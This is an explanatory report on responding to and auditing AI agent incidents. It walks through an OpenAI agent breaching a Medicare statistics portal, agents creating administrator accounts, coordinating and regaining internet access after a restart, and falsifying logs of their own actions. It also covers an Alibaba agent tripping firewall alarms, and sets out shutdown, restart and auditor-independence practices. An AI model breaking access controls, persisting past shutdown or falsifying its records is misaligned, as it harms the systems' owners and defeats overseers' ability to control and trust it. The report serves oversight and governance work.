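On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past the access controls of a website that held aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government called the impact relatively minor and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

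The delays were much longer than at Hugging Face. The dates come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Event | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI e-mailed the agency that runs the site | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff saw the e-mail | 11 September | 84 |
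| The Prime Minister's office learned of it | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI found the access only because it searched its old records after the Hugging Face breach. It said it spent the month before its e-mail "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The e-mail went to a public mailbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day. The government's systems never raised an alarm, and its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

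A firm can shorten such delays by agreeing beforehand whom to tell and by when. In case the investor's agent causes trouble at the broker, the duty officer should have a direct number for their counterpart there and permission to call before the investigation is complete.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper on ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an alarm from outside the training system. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged security violations from the training servers, and the team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alarms kept returning, the developers compared the alarm times with the training records and found that the alarms coincided with the agent's own actions. The firewall could detect the problem without any information about the agent, but the team needed both sets of records to find the cause.

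All three incidents happened while developers were training or testing models, often with fewer safeguards than a commercial agent has. They are little evidence of how often a fund-buying agent would break into anything. The slow responses are more relevant, because any firm can have unclear alarms and unread mailboxes.

### Stopping an agent

The duty officer and the gate's automatic limits can already stop the agent without its owner's consent. The duty officer shouldn't have to prove that an alarm is real before stopping the agent, and the owner should be able to stop it too. Restarting it requires two people, at least one from outside the owner's team.

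The quickest step is to make the gate refuse every new order from the agent, which works even while the agent is running. Staff then revoke the agent's credentials for the gate, data feeds, e-mail and any other system. They also have to look for access the agent created for itself. At OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had set up. Afterwards, someone should try the old credentials to confirm that they fail.

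What happens to the investor's order depends on how far it has got.

| Order when the agent stops | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the gate | Refuse it |
| Approved but not sent | Cancel the authorisation |
| Sent to the broker but not completed | Ask the broker to cancel, and count the order as pending until it confirms |
| Completed | Check it, and decide whether to sell |
| Half of a pair, such as a sale without the purchase that should follow | Have a portfolio manager decide whether to finish it |

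Stopping the agent between two linked trades can do harm. If it has sold 30,000 euros of the investor's shares to buy government debt, a stop leaves the money in cash, which is safe enough. But if it has bought one fund and was about to sell another to stay within her 30% limit, a stop leaves her over the limit.

Work the agent has already started may also continue after staff stop the agent. Lu points out that the agent may have delegated tasks to other agents, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that runs by itself. A program might also start a task when the agent's regular signal stops, so staff have to disable that task before they stop the agent. Lu's shutdown design records everything the agent starts in a log the agent can't edit, and uses the log to cancel that work. If the log has gaps, staff may have to stop unrelated work as well.

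A separate check should then look for programs still running, tasks still waiting and access still open. For example, OpenAI staff had reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind the breach, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut that down too.

Shutting down the agent can't reverse what has already happened outside the firm. If the agent has sent a client's details to a stranger, or a broker has completed an order the agent placed, the firm has to deal with the consequences separately.

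### Evidence for a restart

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why fixing a known fault is not enough to make agents ready to restart. Staff had closed the route that gave the agents administrator access, but the people in charge had not understood that agents were cooperating and getting onto the internet. By the early hours of 8 July, agents were online again by another route.

Before the investor's firm restarts its agent, it should have evidence that:

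1. Investigators can explain what the agent did and why the checks let it happen.
2. The repaired checks stop the recorded actions in a safe copy, and still pass the ordinary tests with seeded faults.
3. The old credentials no longer work, and nobody has found accounts or tasks the agent left behind.
4. Someone has reviewed the agent's saved memory, instructions and settings, since these could restart the same behaviour.
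5. Clients and other firms affected by the incident know about it.

The second point is hard to satisfy if the cause was bad data. Suppose the agent bought the mislabelled fund for forty clients. Correcting that one label would make the replay succeed, but the next false label would still get through. The firm should replay the purchases with the false label in place and see whether the second source or the exposure cap limits the damage.

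The agent can then restart with lower limits, for example with a person approving every order for the first week. If the firm can't find the cause, it may have to keep those restrictions or retire the agent. Chandrasekhar and colleagues list reducing permissions, retraining and decommissioning among the possible remedies.

### What an outside auditor adds

A firm's own investigators may be reluctant to find that their managers ignored an alarm. *Independent Oversight*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends a review board of outside experts who have no conflicts of interest and can examine near misses as well as failures. It also warns that qualified experts are hard to find and that a conflict of interest can bias the review.

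OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. These entries could have misled an auditor who relied only on the agents' records.

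The length of access also affected the findings. The investigators had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. On the third visit, they learned that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was one agent's name. There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

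METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An auditor of the investor's firm rarely needs training data, but does need:

- the gate's code, its rules and the history of changes to them;
- read access to the whole log, including refused orders;
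- a safe copy in which to plant faults without telling the staff who answer alarms;
- private interviews with those staff;
- records directly from the broker and the depositary.

The last item lets the auditor find the false label on the investor's fund, which she can't do by rerunning the gate's decisions.

The auditor must also choose her own random sample of orders. If the firm chooses the sample, or removes awkward orders from the list before she draws it, she can't use it to estimate how many of the firm's orders are faulty.

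### When the audited firm pays

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a personal post on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, compares AI oversight to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid for the ratings of their own products and supplied much of the information behind them, while regulators relied on the ratings instead of judging for themselves. The post argues that AI oversight has the same structure, and that the problem is worse because the overseeing system may run on the same model as the agent.

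The comparison is a good guide to an auditor's incentives, but the post goes too far in treating one law firm's invented citations as proof that human review can't work. It proposes building more reliable models instead, but somebody would still have to verify that they were reliable, and somebody would have to decide who pays for that verification.

Readers replied in May 2026 with other ideas. One wanted open-source control software, separate from the companies that sell models, with fixed checks that anyone could inspect. This would make a gate easier to audit, but it would not change who pays the auditor. Like any other gate, the software would also approve a false label. Another reader proposed a public record of AI failures, updated monthly. This could help with the conflict of interest, because clients could see which auditors had approved systems that later failed.

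METR's investigation shows that not paying an auditor is not enough to make it independent. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI still chose the dates METR could examine, provided the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. OpenAI's response to the incident was outside the investigation's scope, so METR did not judge the 27 June decision to let the tests continue.

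METR says it stands by its conclusions and that the cuts removed nothing important to them, except where its report notes otherwise. It also says it worried while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested making such investigations compulsory after serious incidents.

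Compulsory access would remove the concern about auditors working by invitation, but it requires a law. Without one, the investor's firm can still reduce the conflict of interest. Its board can appoint the auditor for a fixed term at a fee agreed in advance, so that managers can't punish her for reporting bad news. Her contract can let her publish the limits of her access and report directly to the regulator. She should get evidence from the broker and the depositary wherever possible, because Wirecard's auditors relied heavily on what its management told them.

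### Audits of developers and audits of deployed agents

The investor needs an audit of the deployed agent, which examines her firm's gate, data and staff. An audit of the developer examines how the company that builds the model manages its risks, but even a well-run developer can't know whether her firm's data feed labels a fund correctly.

Most recent rules and promises concern developers. Illinois SB 315 applies to companies that build the most capable models. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

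California's bill AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to enrol with the state and for people to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make a bad auditor easier to identify, but an enrolled auditor still needs a contract that guarantees access to the evidence. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, according to Information Age.

The investor's firm can't rely on any of these measures to audit its own agent. If it buys the agent from a supplier, it should agree before signing on what the auditor can access, including the supplier's records of incidents and model changes.
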